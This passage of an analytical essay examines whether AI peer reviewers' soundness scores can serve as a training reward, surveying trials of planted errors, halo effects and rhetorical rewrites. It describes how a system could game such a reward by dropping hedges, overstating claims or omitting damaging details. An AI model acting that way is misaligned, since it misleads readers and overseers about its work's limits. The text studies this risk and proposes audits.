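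*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a larger trial at the same journal that tested whether training would help. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomized trials. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package with exercises, and a control group got no training. Reviewers received the second paper two or three months later and the third about six months after that.

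| Major errors found, out of nine | Paper 1 (before training) | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | about the same in all groups | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-teaching package | | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| All reviewers | 2.58 | 2.71 | 3.0 |

The averages for all reviewers come from a later publication on the same trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008). Training helped reviewers find about one more error in the second paper they reviewed. By the third paper, the advantage was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment, mainly because the untrained reviewers had improved. Even the best group found little more than a third of the major errors.

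Longer or more personal help for reviewers has not clearly worked better. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, pools four trials with 616 reviewers, including the BMJ trial and others that tried mentoring or feedback from editors. It finds no effect on review quality, although the estimate is imprecise and the trials differ.

These counts probably make reviewers look less sensitive to bad research than they are. Schroter and colleagues note that some reviewers may have stopped looking for errors once they had found enough to reject the paper. In the control group, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper after finding only about two of its nine major errors. The relevant measure for a soundness reward is how far the score falls when a paper gets worse, and a reviewer who spots one fatal error may lower the score as much as one who lists all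 nine. But the researchers did not send anyone the same papers without the errors, so nobody knows how many reviewers would have rejected those versions anyway.

Reviewers who recommended rejection were more likely to have noticed errors. The most commonly noticed error was biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigned patients to treatments. In each of the three papers, more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection found it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection. This suggests that errors affect reviewers' recommendations when reviewers notice them, and that the main problem is that they often don't.

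Missing errors of this kind might be forgivable, since judging a method takes background knowledge. In *STRICTA*, Dycke, Zečević and colleagues (2024) broke the critical reading of a paper into explicit steps and collected more than 4,000 such steps from experts reading more than 20 biomedical papers. Differences in background knowledge were a major reason the experts' judgments varied. One reviewer's soundness score therefore depends partly on what that reviewer knows.

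But reviewers also miss problems they could find from the paper alone. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites an experiment with a fictitious manuscript in which 68% of reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In Dycke and Gurevych's definition, this is a break between R(c) and c. An AI system can easily cause one by writing a stronger conclusion than its experiments support.

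### Identical methods with different scores

The planted-error trials show that reviewers overlook a lot, but not whether the rest of a paper affects how they judge its methods. *Journal bias*, in Science News, describes an experiment that addressed this more directly. A team including Leopold, an orthopedic surgeon at the University of Washington, sent reviewers a made-up clinical trial report with five planted errors. The report had two versions with word-for-word identical methods sections, but the treatments differed in effect in only one of them.

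Two orthopedics journals received reports from 210 reviewers. Of those who read the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who read the other version. Reviewers of the positive version also found fewer of the planted errors (an average of 0.41, compared with 0.85) and gave the identical methods section a higher score (8.24, compared with 7.53).

This looks like a halo effect, in which one good impression lifts every score. The reviewers scored methods separately, but a positive result still raised that score. Their lower scores for the version that found no difference are partly defensible, because a sensible reviewer would wonder whether the study was large enough to detect one. But both versions contained the same errors, and the reviewers who saw the positive version were, if anything, too generous.

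People outside peer review can also judge a study's soundness by its result. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, gave people a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Readers considered the study sound when its outcome fitted their existing beliefs and judged the same study harshly when it did not.

If AI reviewers share this tendency, a soundness reward would favor papers with positive or welcome results, and a system could raise its score by reporting only the experiments that worked. Rewriting a paper without changing its content would not reveal this gaming, because the results would stay the same. To detect it, an auditor would have to reverse the finding while keeping the methods fixed, as Leopold's team did.

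### Why correlated scores are ambiguous

Experiments like this are rare, but conferences produce thousands of review scores, which might also show a halo effect. Reviewers who give a paper high scores on individual criteria tend to give it a high overall rating too. *FARS* (2026) reports 282 human reviews of 140 papers by a fully automated research system. The correlation with the overall rating was 0.74 for contribution, 0.65 for soundness and 0.45 for presentation. The order is the same as in the ICLR reviews that Kitch and Shah analyzed.

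These numbers don't show whether soundness and presentation scores move together. If the two scores correlate with the same rating at 0.65 and 0.45, their correlation with each other could be anything from about −0.38 to 0.97.

Even a strong correlation between them would have two explanations. Suppose that a reviewer who judged each quality entirely by itself would give a paper s for soundness and p for presentation, and that a general impression h adds to both. The scores on the form are then

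S = s + h and P = p + h.

If h is unrelated to s and p, the covariance of the two scores (a measure of how much they vary together) is

cov(S, P) = cov(s, p) + var(h).

The first term is positive if careful researchers also tend to write well. The second is the halo effect. A covariance of 0.3 could come entirely from either term, and the data would look the same. The source matters a lot to a developer. If it is the first term, a system that learns to write better will raise P without changing S. If it is the second, prose that improves the reviewer's general impression will raise S too.

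In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) used a statistical detector to find ICLR 2024 and 2025 papers with a substantial share of machine-written text. Human reviewers gave these papers lower average scores than other papers on presentation (2.30 against 2.61), contribution (2.04 against 2.35) and soundness (2.23 against 2.59). The three drops are nearly equal, and their cause is unclear. Reviewers may have disliked the prose and marked everything down, or authors with weaker research may rely more on language models. Sharma and colleagues found more of these papers among the weaker submissions, which supports the second explanation but doesn't exclude the first.

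*Certification under Cheap Generation* compared reviewers of the same paper and estimated that higher presentation scores go with higher overall ratings. Good papers being better written can't fully explain this, because the paper's real merits are the same for every reviewer. But reviewers can also differ for legitimate reasons. One who knows the field may follow a terse proof that loses another, and so give higher marks for both clarity and soundness.

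A stricter method would correlate one reviewer's soundness score with a different reviewer's presentation score. This would remove the effect of impressions peculiar to one reviewer, but not the effect of prose that impresses both. It would also need many papers, because reviewers often disagree. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that even the average ratings of two separate panels of three reviewers would correlate at only 0.36 for ICLR 2027.

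Small shifts from a halo effect could still matter at a conference, because many papers are near the acceptance threshold. Kitch and Shah calculate that the decision on about 30% of ICLR 2026 submissions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changed the overall rating by one step.

Decent writing does not always raise human reviewers' soundness scores to the level of their presentation scores, though. In the ICLR data, human reviewers gave papers without much machine-written text almost the same average for presentation (2.61) as for soundness (2.59). Reviewers of the papers in *FARS* gave an average of 2.46 for presentation and 2.15 for soundness, but the two groups may have had different standards.

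## Whether AI soundness scores move when only the writing changes

An experiment that changes a paper's writing but not its research can show whether good prose raises soundness scores or just tends to accompany sound research, which conference scores can't show. Such experiments are much easier to run on AI reviewers than on people, because an AI reviewer can read each of 35 versions of the same paper with no memory of the others.

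### Rewriting 120 papers in opposite directions

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, by Li and colleagues, tested 24 rewritten versions of each of 120 submissions to ICLR 2026. They took 20 submissions from each of six bands of average human rating and removed anything that identified the authors. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then rewrote each paper along six dimensions, each making a positive and a negative version per dimension from the same original.

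| Dimension | Positive version | Negative version |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty stance | States supported claims and novelty more assertively | States them more cautiously |
| Evidence framing | Emphasizes the comparisons and patterns in the results | Plays down the method's advantage |
| Scope framing | Describes the findings more broadly | Ties them to the settings tested |
| Contribution salience | Puts the contributions up front and signposts them | Works them into the narrative |
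| Technical register | Uses more formal and explicit technical language | Uses plainer language |
| Linguistic complexity | Uses more sophisticated words and sentences | Uses simpler ones |

These 24 rewrites per paper produced 2,880 manuscripts. In further experiments, the models applied all six positive changes at once or rewrote a paper several times, which brought the total to 4,200, including the originals. Five AI reviewers (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5) scored the manuscripts under a standard prompt and a strict one, with no information about how they had been changed.

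Li and colleagues instructed the rewriting models to preserve the methods, experimental settings, reported values and scientific meaning. A program also checked that citations, mathematical environments, code and other structural elements matched the original. But the models did not have to keep the exact meaning of every sentence, and they could revise captions, tables and the interpretation of results. The rewrites are therefore more likely to have changed a paper's claims than the research behind them.

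This matters because a paper is sound, in Dycke and Gurevych's sense, only if its results support its claims. Making a claim bolder could have made a paper less sound but not more sound, because the same results can't support a bold claim better than a modest one. Any bolder claims should therefore have lowered the soundness scores of the assertive versions.

Papers that an AI reviewer first rated low tended to rise after rewriting, and papers it first rated high tended to fall. With positive evidence framing, for example, the average change under the standard prompt was +1.05 for papers first rated 1 to 3 and −0.19 for those first rated 8 to 10. When GPT-5.5 was the reviewer, papers in the lowest group gained 0.4 to 0.5 points even when the rewrite made their novelty claims more cautious. A paper whose first score was low by chance will usually score higher on a second reading, however it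 is rewritten. Each paper's positive and negative rewrites share the same first score, so comparing them with each other removes most of this effect.

### Confidence earns more than formality

The changes in overall rating below are averages over both rewriting models, all five reviewers and both prompts.

| Dimension | Positive version | Negative version | Gap | Papers (of 120) whose positive version scored higher |
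|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | +0.289 | −0.303 | 0.59 | 116 |
| Novelty stance | +0.187 | −0.353 | 0.54 | 117 |
| Scope framing | +0.136 | −0.289 | 0.43 | 113 |
| Contribution salience | +0.192 | +0.049 | 0.14 | 79 |
| Technical register | +0.142 | +0.034 | 0.11 | 73 |
| Linguistic complexity | +0.017 | +0.006 | 0.01 | 62 |

Claiming novelty more cautiously lowered the rating by nearly twice as much as claiming it more assertively raised it. A system would therefore gain a little by making ordinary academic prose bolder, and more by removing careful qualifications from a cautious draft. Framing the evidence more favorably raised the rating about as much as framing it less favorably lowered it. Drawing attention to the comparisons that a method wins added 0.289 points, even though the reader could already find them in the tables.

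These shifts are large enough to affect decisions. The share of reviews with an overall rating of at least 6, which Li and colleagues treat as a weak accept, differed by 13 percentage points between the two evidence framings and by 12 between the two novelty stances.

Formal language had a much smaller effect. The more formal versions gained 0.142 points, but the plainer ones also gained 0.034, so formality accounts for a gap of only about 0.11, and 40 of the 120 papers scored higher in the plainer version. Sophisticated vocabulary made almost no difference. This is mildly reassuring about formalism, but it doesn't settle Lipton and Steinhardt's complaint about "mathiness", because the rewriting models made a paper's existing technical content more formal without adding theorems. A closer test would insert a correct theorem that supports none of the paper's claims, much as Eriksson added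 a meaningless equation to an abstract.

The five AI reviewers generally gave higher scores to assertive framing, but they differed in how much rewriting itself changed the score, and in which direction. Claude Sonnet 5 usually rated rewrites lower than the originals. It took an average of 0.31 points off GPT-5.5's rewrites with positive evidence framing and 0.44 off the negative versions.

Making more changes raised ratings by only a limited amount. When Opus 4.8 applied all six positive changes together, ratings rose by 0.29 under the standard prompt, slightly less than the 0.32 from evidence framing alone. When GPT-5.5 applied the same six changes, ratings rose by only 0.02. A second round of rewriting by Opus raised its gain to 0.41, and a third added little.

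Li and colleagues also gave the rewriting model an AI review of its draft and told it to address the weaknesses by revising the text. The resulting papers scored slightly lower on average than papers rewritten a second time without feedback. Rewording may therefore stop raising scores after a point, which in the earlier model would push a system toward other ways of raising its score. However, these rewriting models followed fixed instructions, and a system that learned from thousands of scores might find wording that scores higher.

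### Soundness scores follow the framing

The soundness score also responded to confident framing. If only the overall rating had responded, a separate soundness reward would solve the problem. The next table shows the gap between the positive and negative versions on each criterion, calculated from the appendix to Li and colleagues' paper. All three criteria use a scale of 1 to 4, and each cell gives the gap under the standard prompt, then under the strict one.

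| Dimension | Soundness | Contribution | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | 0.16, 0.23 | 0.22, 0.29 | 0.02, 0.05 |
| Novelty stance | 0.16, 0.20 | 0.22, 0.26 | 0.07, 0.06 |
| Scope framing | 0.07, 0.08 | 0.21, 0.19 | 0.01, 0.00 |
| Contribution salience | 0.01, 0.04 | 0.06, 0.09 | 0.04, 0.03 |
| Technical register | 0.04, 0.06 | 0.03, 0.04 | 0.06, 0.04 |
| Linguistic complexity | 0.02, −0.01 | 0.01, 0.02 | −0.07, −0.03 |

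Rewriting how a paper framed its evidence and its claims to novelty changed soundness scores two to seven times as much as presentation scores. Reviewers treated these changes in writing as improvements in the science.

A soundness gap of 0.16 would result if one review in six gave the assertive version an extra point. That is about 5% of the scale's range. On the overall rating, the standard-prompt gap for either dimension was a little under half a point on a ten-point scale, which is also about 5% of the range. The comparison is rough, because reviewers may spread their scores differently on the two scales, but it provides no evidence that a developer would avoid the effects of these two kinds of framing by rewarding soundness alone. For scope, broad and narrow versions were also about 5% apart on the overall rating but only about 2% apart on soundness, so a soundness reward would give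 a system less reason to exaggerate how widely its findings apply.

The direction of the changes is as troubling as their size, because bolder claims about the same results raised the soundness score. Under the standard prompt, assertive novelty claims raised it by 0.059 and cautious ones lowered it by 0.101, though the cautious claims should have been at least as well supported. Claiming a broader scope raised it by 0.069, even though stretching a finding beyond the settings tested is a form of over-claiming. Part of the increase for broader scope probably came from the rewriting itself, since most rewrites raised soundness a little, including those that used plainer language.

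Average changes can hide these effects. Li and colleagues report that soundness scores changed by between −0.06 and +0.14 on average over all twelve kinds of rewrite, depending on the models and the prompt. These averages don't show that soundness scores are robust, because half the rewrites pushed in the opposite direction to the other half and the effects cancel. For novelty stance under the standard prompt, for example, changes of +0.059 and −0.101 average to about −0.02.

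The same analysis correlates the change in a paper's soundness score with the change in its overall rating. The correlation ranges from about zero for one combination of models to 0.63 for another, and some reviewers' overall ratings followed the contribution score more closely. Li and colleagues call this co-movement, not causation. A halo effect could produce the same pattern, so a developer can't tell from the criterion scores why a rating went up.

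### Asking reviewers not to reward presentation

One possible remedy is to tell the reviewer to ignore the prose. Under the strict prompt, reviewers were told to find concrete evidence before giving high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment.

The strict prompt lowered the average overall rating of the rewritten papers from 6.30 to 4.93, and 95% of papers scored lower. For the original papers, contribution scores fell by half a point and soundness scores by 0.3, while presentation scores barely moved. The papers stayed in roughly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between the two prompts.

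But the reviewers did not become consistently less sensitive to framing. Averaged over all the models, the overall-rating gap between positive and negative evidence framing grew from 0.46 to 0.72 points, while the gap for scope stayed at about 0.4. For evidence framing written by GPT-5.5, Qwen's gap shrank from 0.46 to 0.35, while Gemini's grew from 0.30 to 1.11. Under the standard prompt, Gemini rated 98% of the original papers 6 or higher, which may have left it little room to raise scores for anything. If so, a lenient reviewer can look robust to framing because it rates nearly every paper highly.

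The soundness gaps in the table grew as well, from 0.16 to 0.23 for evidence framing. The instruction may have backfired because a reviewer that has to find concrete evidence may give higher scores to a paper that keeps pointing to its evidence. Whatever the reason, a developer who saw scores drop after tightening the prompt would be wrong to conclude that the reviewer had stopped rewarding style.

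### Hedging and fluent English

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence separately from the fluency of a native English speaker. Claude Opus 5 wrote four versions of each paper in a sample of 504 from ICLR 2026, half of them accepted and half rejected. Two versions differed in confidence. Of the other two, one had features that linguists associate with native academic English, such as a wider vocabulary, and the other had features they associate with non-native academic English, such as a narrower one. Both were grammatical and fit for publication.

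The confident and hedged versions differ mainly in their use of hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", and boosters, such as "clearly" and "demonstrates". Six AI reviewers scored the versions one at a time. The table shows how often each version of a pair got the higher overall rating. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| AI reviewer | Confident version higher | Hedged version higher | Native version higher | Non-native version higher |
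|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 19% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 24% | 19% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 19% | 17% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 37% | 34% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 17% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 33% | 32% |

All six models scored confident papers significantly higher than hedged ones, and none gave significantly different scores to papers in native and non-native English. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted the confident version but not the hedged version for 21.0% of papers, and the reverse for 2.8%.

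Four of the six reviewers gave native-style papers higher clarity scores, but soundness scores were largely unaffected. This is how separate scores are supposed to work, and it means a soundness reward would give a system little reason to improve its vocabulary. However, all six reviewers gave confident versions higher soundness scores, while only three also found them clearer.

The comparison with the unaltered papers again suggests that hedging lowers reviewers' scores more than confidence raises them. Hedged versions scored below the originals with every reviewer, while confident versions scored above them only with GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3, and below them with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini. The hedged versions also differed much more from the originals, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. As instructed, the rewrites also left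 out references to appendices, which may have made them look less complete than the originals. This affects the confident and hedged versions equally, so comparing them with each other is more reliable than comparing either with the originals.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested the effects of hedges and boosters separately, using three of the reviewers. Adding hedges to confident papers lowered their scores with all three. Removing boosters significantly changed only Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores. Adding boosters to hedged papers lowered scores, perhaps because a sentence that is both tentative and emphatic reads badly. A program made these edits from word lists, so clumsy sentences could also explain some of the drop in scores when hedges were added.

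Shortening the neutral prompt did little or nothing to weaken Claude Sonnet 4.6's preference for confident papers. When told to weigh style heavily, the model began to favor native English by about four to one. So instructions can create a style preference that a reviewer otherwise lacks, even though the strict prompt in the other experiment failed to remove existing ones.

The AI reviewer that best matched human scores also had the most lopsided preference for confident writing. On the original papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to the average of the human reviewers than a held-out human reviewer did (0.88 against 0.84 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement), yet it preferred confident writing by seven to one. A developer who chose a reviewer by its agreement with human scores would therefore not have avoided this bias.

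The effects are easy to miss in a single paper. GPT-5.5 rated confident versions 3.62 on average and hedged versions 3.48, while its ratings of an unchanged paper typically varied by about half a point between reviews. But training combines scores from many papers, so it can pick up a small, consistent preference.

Li and colleagues cite two papers in which AI reviewers' scores changed when only the writing did. In Du's *TRAP* (2025), changing the style of a paper's title altered the scores given to the same abstract. In Yang and colleagues' *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), revising only the presentation of full papers raised their scores.

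### Whether clearer writing reveals soundness

A defender of AI reviewers could reply that these score changes are partly legitimate, because reviewers can credit only the soundness they can see. If a paper makes the comparison that supports its main claim hard to find, a reviewer may reasonably doubt the claim. A rewrite that brings the comparison forward then makes the score more accurate, even though the research is no sounder.

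This reply is most plausible for evidence framing, since the positive versions pointed readers to results already in the paper. It may also explain the small gains from more explicit technical language. It is less plausible for novelty and confidence. If a method is said to "appear to" improve accuracy, the experiment is still visible, and readers can check the claim against the same table.

If the writing changes raised soundness scores mainly by making papers clearer, clarity and presentation scores should have risen too. In Li and colleagues' experiment they hardly did. Under the standard prompt, evidence framing produced a soundness gap of 0.16 but a presentation gap of only 0.02. Three of Macharla Vasu and colleagues' reviewers gave confident papers higher soundness scores without finding them significantly clearer. Most reviewers found native-style English clearer, but it did not raise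 soundness scores. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that when reworded abstracts raised a paper's rating, soundness scores rose more than presentation scores, although the abstracts were no more fluent than before. Clarity is a more plausible explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave confident versions the higher clarity score ten times as often as hedged ones, and a paper with a hedge every 75 words or so may well be tiresome to read.

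The rewrites don't seem to have helped reviewers tell which papers were sound. If they had, strong papers should have gained and weak ones should often have lost. But the preference for assertive framing appeared at every level of human rating that had enough papers to judge, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues found a preference for confidence among both accepted and rejected papers. When the rewriting models applied all six positive changes together, papers that people had rated 1 to 3 gained 0.28 points on average, and those rated 6 to 7 gained 0.10. This test isn't decisive, because human ratings are a noisy guide to soundness and weak papers may have had more bad writing to fix.

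A better defense of the reviewers' dislike of hedging is that human authors often hedge because their evidence is weak, so hedges can be informative. But a reviewer can learn nothing from hedges that a model adds or removes without looking at the evidence, as in these experiments. A system rewarded for soundness scores would learn to stop hedging whether or not its results had become more certain. It would then be less honest about the limits of its work, and the ICML instructions count that honesty as part of soundness.

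### Using rewrites to audit a trained system

These findings complicate one of the tests suggested earlier, in which an editor rewrites a trained system's papers in plain, cautious prose to see whether the gain in soundness score disappears. Cautious prose by itself lowers AI soundness scores, so some of the gain would disappear even if all of it came from better research. The editor should instead rewrite papers from before and after training in the same style and measure how much of the difference in scores remains. A neutral style would be better than a cautious one, since heavy hedging might hide real improvements.

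During training, a developer could also have one model rewrite every draft in a standard style before the soundness reviewer reads it. The trained system would then gain less from removing hedges, but it could still choose which comparisons to report and which experiments to leave out.

None of these three papers adds ablations to a manuscript, so they don't show how more laborious ways of looking rigorous affect soundness scores. To test this, a researcher could take a paper that supports all but one of its claims and make two versions of it. One would add tables of ablations that are irrelevant to every claim, and the other would add equally long tables that support the unsupported claim. If AI reviewers raised the soundness score by the same amount for both, they would be rewarding the number of experiments regardless of whether those experiments supported the paper's claims.

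## Whether AI reviewers notice when the science is worse

The rewriting experiments measured how AI soundness scores respond to a paper's appearance. A developer also needs to know how far the scores fall when the research itself gets worse (s_r in the illustrative model). Some researchers have tested this by planting flaws in papers and comparing the reviews before and after. Others have checked whether scores rise with the quality of real papers.

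### Breaking the reasoning in 133 papers

Dycke and Gurevych used their definition of soundness to damage papers in a controlled way. They started with 133 papers accepted at ICLR, NeurIPS and two language-processing conferences, because most accepted papers should be sound. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, identified which results support each conclusion and which conclusions support each finding. It then broke one of these links and changed the paper's text, tables or captions to match.

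This produced 391 flawed versions. Some edits turned a correlation into a cause, reversed a causal claim, or dropped the conditions under which a finding held. Others added an unsupported claim to a conclusion or weakened a result until it no longer supported the conclusion. For comparison, a second model made 540 harmless versions by switching between active and passive voice, changing American spelling to British, adding small language errors, or moving tables and captions.

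One paper in the set reports that a training method called MFT raised accuracy by 5% on GSM8K, a collection of school math problems. The flawed version adds "an even greater improvement of 7%", which no experiment in the paper produced. In the definition's notation, R(c) contains a result supporting the 5% but none supporting the 7%, so the conclusion c is unsound, and so is any finding that depends on it. A reviewer could catch this by looking for the 7% in the results.

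AI reviewers then reviewed every version, and Dycke and Gurevych compared each review with the same reviewer's review of the original. They counted comments about the experiments and reasoning, measured the share of positive statements, and recorded the overall rating. The harmless versions matter because almost any edit to a paper can change an AI review slightly.

None of the AI reviewers responded significantly more to broken reasoning than to harmless edits on any of the three measures. The reviewers included five language models given simple prompts, a system of several cooperating models, and two models fine-tuned on peer reviews. To check that the measures could detect a real reaction, Dycke and Gurevych also simulated an ideal reviewer by paraphrasing the reviews of the original papers, adding a comment about each planted flaw and lowering the rating. This simulated reviewer did respond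 significantly more to broken reasoning on all three measures.

For the simulated reviewer, the gap between the two kinds of edit averaged 1.70 times the standard deviation of the harmless edits' effects. For the real reviewers, it was 0.02 to 0.13 times. This null result doesn't rule out a small gap, but by a rough calculation, an experiment with this many edits would probably have detected one of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The noise was large, since after a harmless edit, an AI reviewer's old and new reviews had only about a quarter to a little over half of their points in common.

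The experiment has some limits as evidence about soundness rewards. It measured what the reviews discussed, their tone and the overall rating, but not a soundness score. The tested models, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, are well behind the best available. Some of the planted flaws were also debatable. Human checkers judged that about 90% of the edits in a sample damaged the paper's soundness, but they agreed only weakly with each other, partly because some edits were as small as adding the word "significant".

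### Newer models find more planted flaws

*ProReviewer* (2026) presents a trained AI reviewer that has since done somewhat better on 115 papers from the same dataset. A flaw counted as detected if the review mentioned it among the paper's weaknesses. By that standard, the reviewer detected only 27% of the flaws, and a competing system with a model about fifty times as large detected 21%.

Stronger models do much better on other papers. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. A reviewer got credit only if it quoted the altered passage and explained what was wrong with it. The table shows the share of errors that GPT-5.5 caught in 24 papers when it read the whole paper with a single prompt and when it worked inside OpenAIReview, an open-source system that reads a paper passage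 by passage and keeps a running summary.

| Planted error | GPT-5.5, single prompt | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claims | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Small changes to formulas and numbers | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| All errors | 59.8% | 71.6% |

The first three categories are the closest to Dycke and Gurevych's edits, and GPT-5.5 caught most of the errors in them. The earlier null result therefore probably reflects the models of the time more than AI reviewers in general, although the two experiments also measured different things. The choice of model still matters a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model, caught only 33.0% of the errors in the same system. Training requires scores for thousands of drafts, which makes a cheap reviewer tempting.

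*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) found a similar limit in psychology. Litvak planted 100 errors in 10 papers and had eleven AI systems review the papers. The best, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, because they often missed different errors. A panel of different models would therefore be harder to get past than any single reviewer.

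All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. In one case, the missing text included the details of preregistration (a public plan made before the data come in) and a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. This gap is worrying for a soundness reward because leaving something out is easy. An AI trained on the reward could learn to omit details that invite criticism, and a reviewer that missed the omission might give the paper a higher score for having fewer visible problems.

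### Why planted flaws may be too easy

Real mistakes seem harder to find than planted ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several review systems on contradictions that a language model had added to papers and on real mistakes, and every system did worse on the real ones. *SoundnessBench* (2026) describes a related pattern in research proposals. The tested model could detect severe methodological flaws planted in 100 proposals that human reviewers had considered sound, but models were too lenient toward the subtler flaws in proposals that reviewers had rated low on soundness. A more aggressive prompt caused too many good proposals to be rejected.

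Nguyen and colleagues suggest one reason to expect this difference. They used language models to write the planted errors, which may make the errors easy for language models to notice. Training would make the problem worse. A system that learns from a reviewer's scores would learn to avoid only the flaws that the reviewer penalizes, so its papers would gradually fill with flaws that the reviewer misses.

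A reviewer can also get a high detection rate by complaining about everything. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 planted errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers. Some of the other comments may identify real problems in the original papers, but Litvak did not check them, so the number of false alarms is unknown. Nguyen and colleagues examined 283 comments that OpenAIReview users had voted down and classed 109 as false positives. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measures false alarms directly by including clean papers, though each of its collections has only 15 papers from a single field.

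A planted false claim can also look a lot like a confident rewrite. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives an example in which "performs comparably to prior methods" becomes "consistently surpasses all prior methods". GPT-5.5 might well catch this, because the results table would contradict it. But in the rewriting experiments, bolder claims that didn't contradict the tables tended to raise soundness scores. A system rewarded by such a reviewer would have an incentive to make the strongest claims it could without a contradiction the reviewer would spot.

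### Better reviews and better scores

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim for AI reviewers. The study used 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts well to comment on drafts before journal submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers. GPT-5.5 compared the human and AI reviews blind, and former journal editors did the same for a sample. The AI reviews were rated better on every criterion and contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

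This result is impressive, especially since the human reviews were unusually good. But King and Worthington judged the quality of reviews and did not plant errors to see how many each reviewer would catch. A review can be accurate, detailed and helpful but still miss the one flaw that invalidates the paper. Their finding on incorrect claims eases some of the worry about false alarms.

In *CMU Paper Reviewer*, a page about a review tool of that name, expert scientists similarly judged each point in a review. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. The page also reports that 95.5% of the CMU tool's points met the benchmark's standard, compared with 57.6% for OpenAIReview, which makes about four times as many points per paper. This comparison comes from the CMU tool's makers, but it fits the complaints of OpenAIReview's users.

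These results concern written criticism. RapidPeer instructs its reviewers to help authors revise and not to focus on whether the paper meets a particular standard. A training algorithm needs a numerical score, and a reviewer that writes good criticism may still score papers inaccurately.

### Finding a flaw, stating it and lowering the score

To penalize a flaw, an AI reviewer has to find it, decide that it matters, and lower the score. Stating the flaw in the review is a separate step, which helps a human reader but doesn't affect training if the algorithm receives only the score.

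Reviewers can fail at any of these steps. *ProReviewer* describes errors that its system noted in its working log but left out of the final review. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that AI reviewers often gave fabricated papers acceptance-level scores even after raising concerns about their integrity.

In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) compared what AI reviewers write with how they score, using 60 real papers. They changed five numbers in each paper's prose to contradict the rest of the paper. Three versions of Claude 5.5 (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest) then reviewed the original and altered papers and rated each from 0 to 100. More than nine in ten reviews of the altered papers quoted at least one of the wrong numbers in their summary, weaknesses or questions, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points. For Haiku and Sonnet, the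 drop was smaller than the typical difference in score between two reviews of the same unchanged paper.

A review can repeat a wrong number in its summary without noticing that it is wrong. About one in ten reviews of the original papers also contained one of the wrong values by coincidence, but this comparison doesn't rule out unquestioning repetition, because the original papers didn't contain the wrong numbers. An earlier pilot gives better evidence that the models can detect these errors. When a model compared the original and altered papers side by side, it preferred the original in 88% to 94% of pairs, and its reasons showed that it had checked the arithmetic.

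It is also unclear how much the score should have fallen, because the correct values were still in the paper or could be worked out from it, and a sensible reviewer might treat the wrong ones as typing errors. The reviewers are much harder to defend on another version, in which Nguyen and Bagci removed the experiments section and every table, leaving no visible results to support any conclusion. Opus took off about 6 points out of 100, Sonnet about 2.5 and Haiku none. The reviewers may have assumed that the missing parts were elsewhere, but a reviewer that assumes this is no use for judging whether evidence supports a claim.

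If reviews that miss a flaw take nothing off, the expected cost of the flaw to the paper is

average penalty = share of reviews that catch the flaw × points those reviews take off.

If nine in ten reviews catch a flaw and each of those takes off 3.5 points, the average penalty is about 3.2 points, and perfect detection would raise it only to 3.5. A reviewer that caught the flaw half the time but took off 20 points when it did would impose an average penalty of 10. This second reviewer would be about three times as useful for training against the flaw, although it would do worse on every benchmark that counts detections.

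Small penalties are a particular problem when style also affects the score. In the rewriting experiments, framing the same evidence favorably rather than unfavorably raised the overall rating by about 5% of the scale. Here, five false numbers lowered the score by less than 3.5% of the scale. The reviewers and scales differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a system facing incentives like these could gain more by presenting its results favorably than by checking them.

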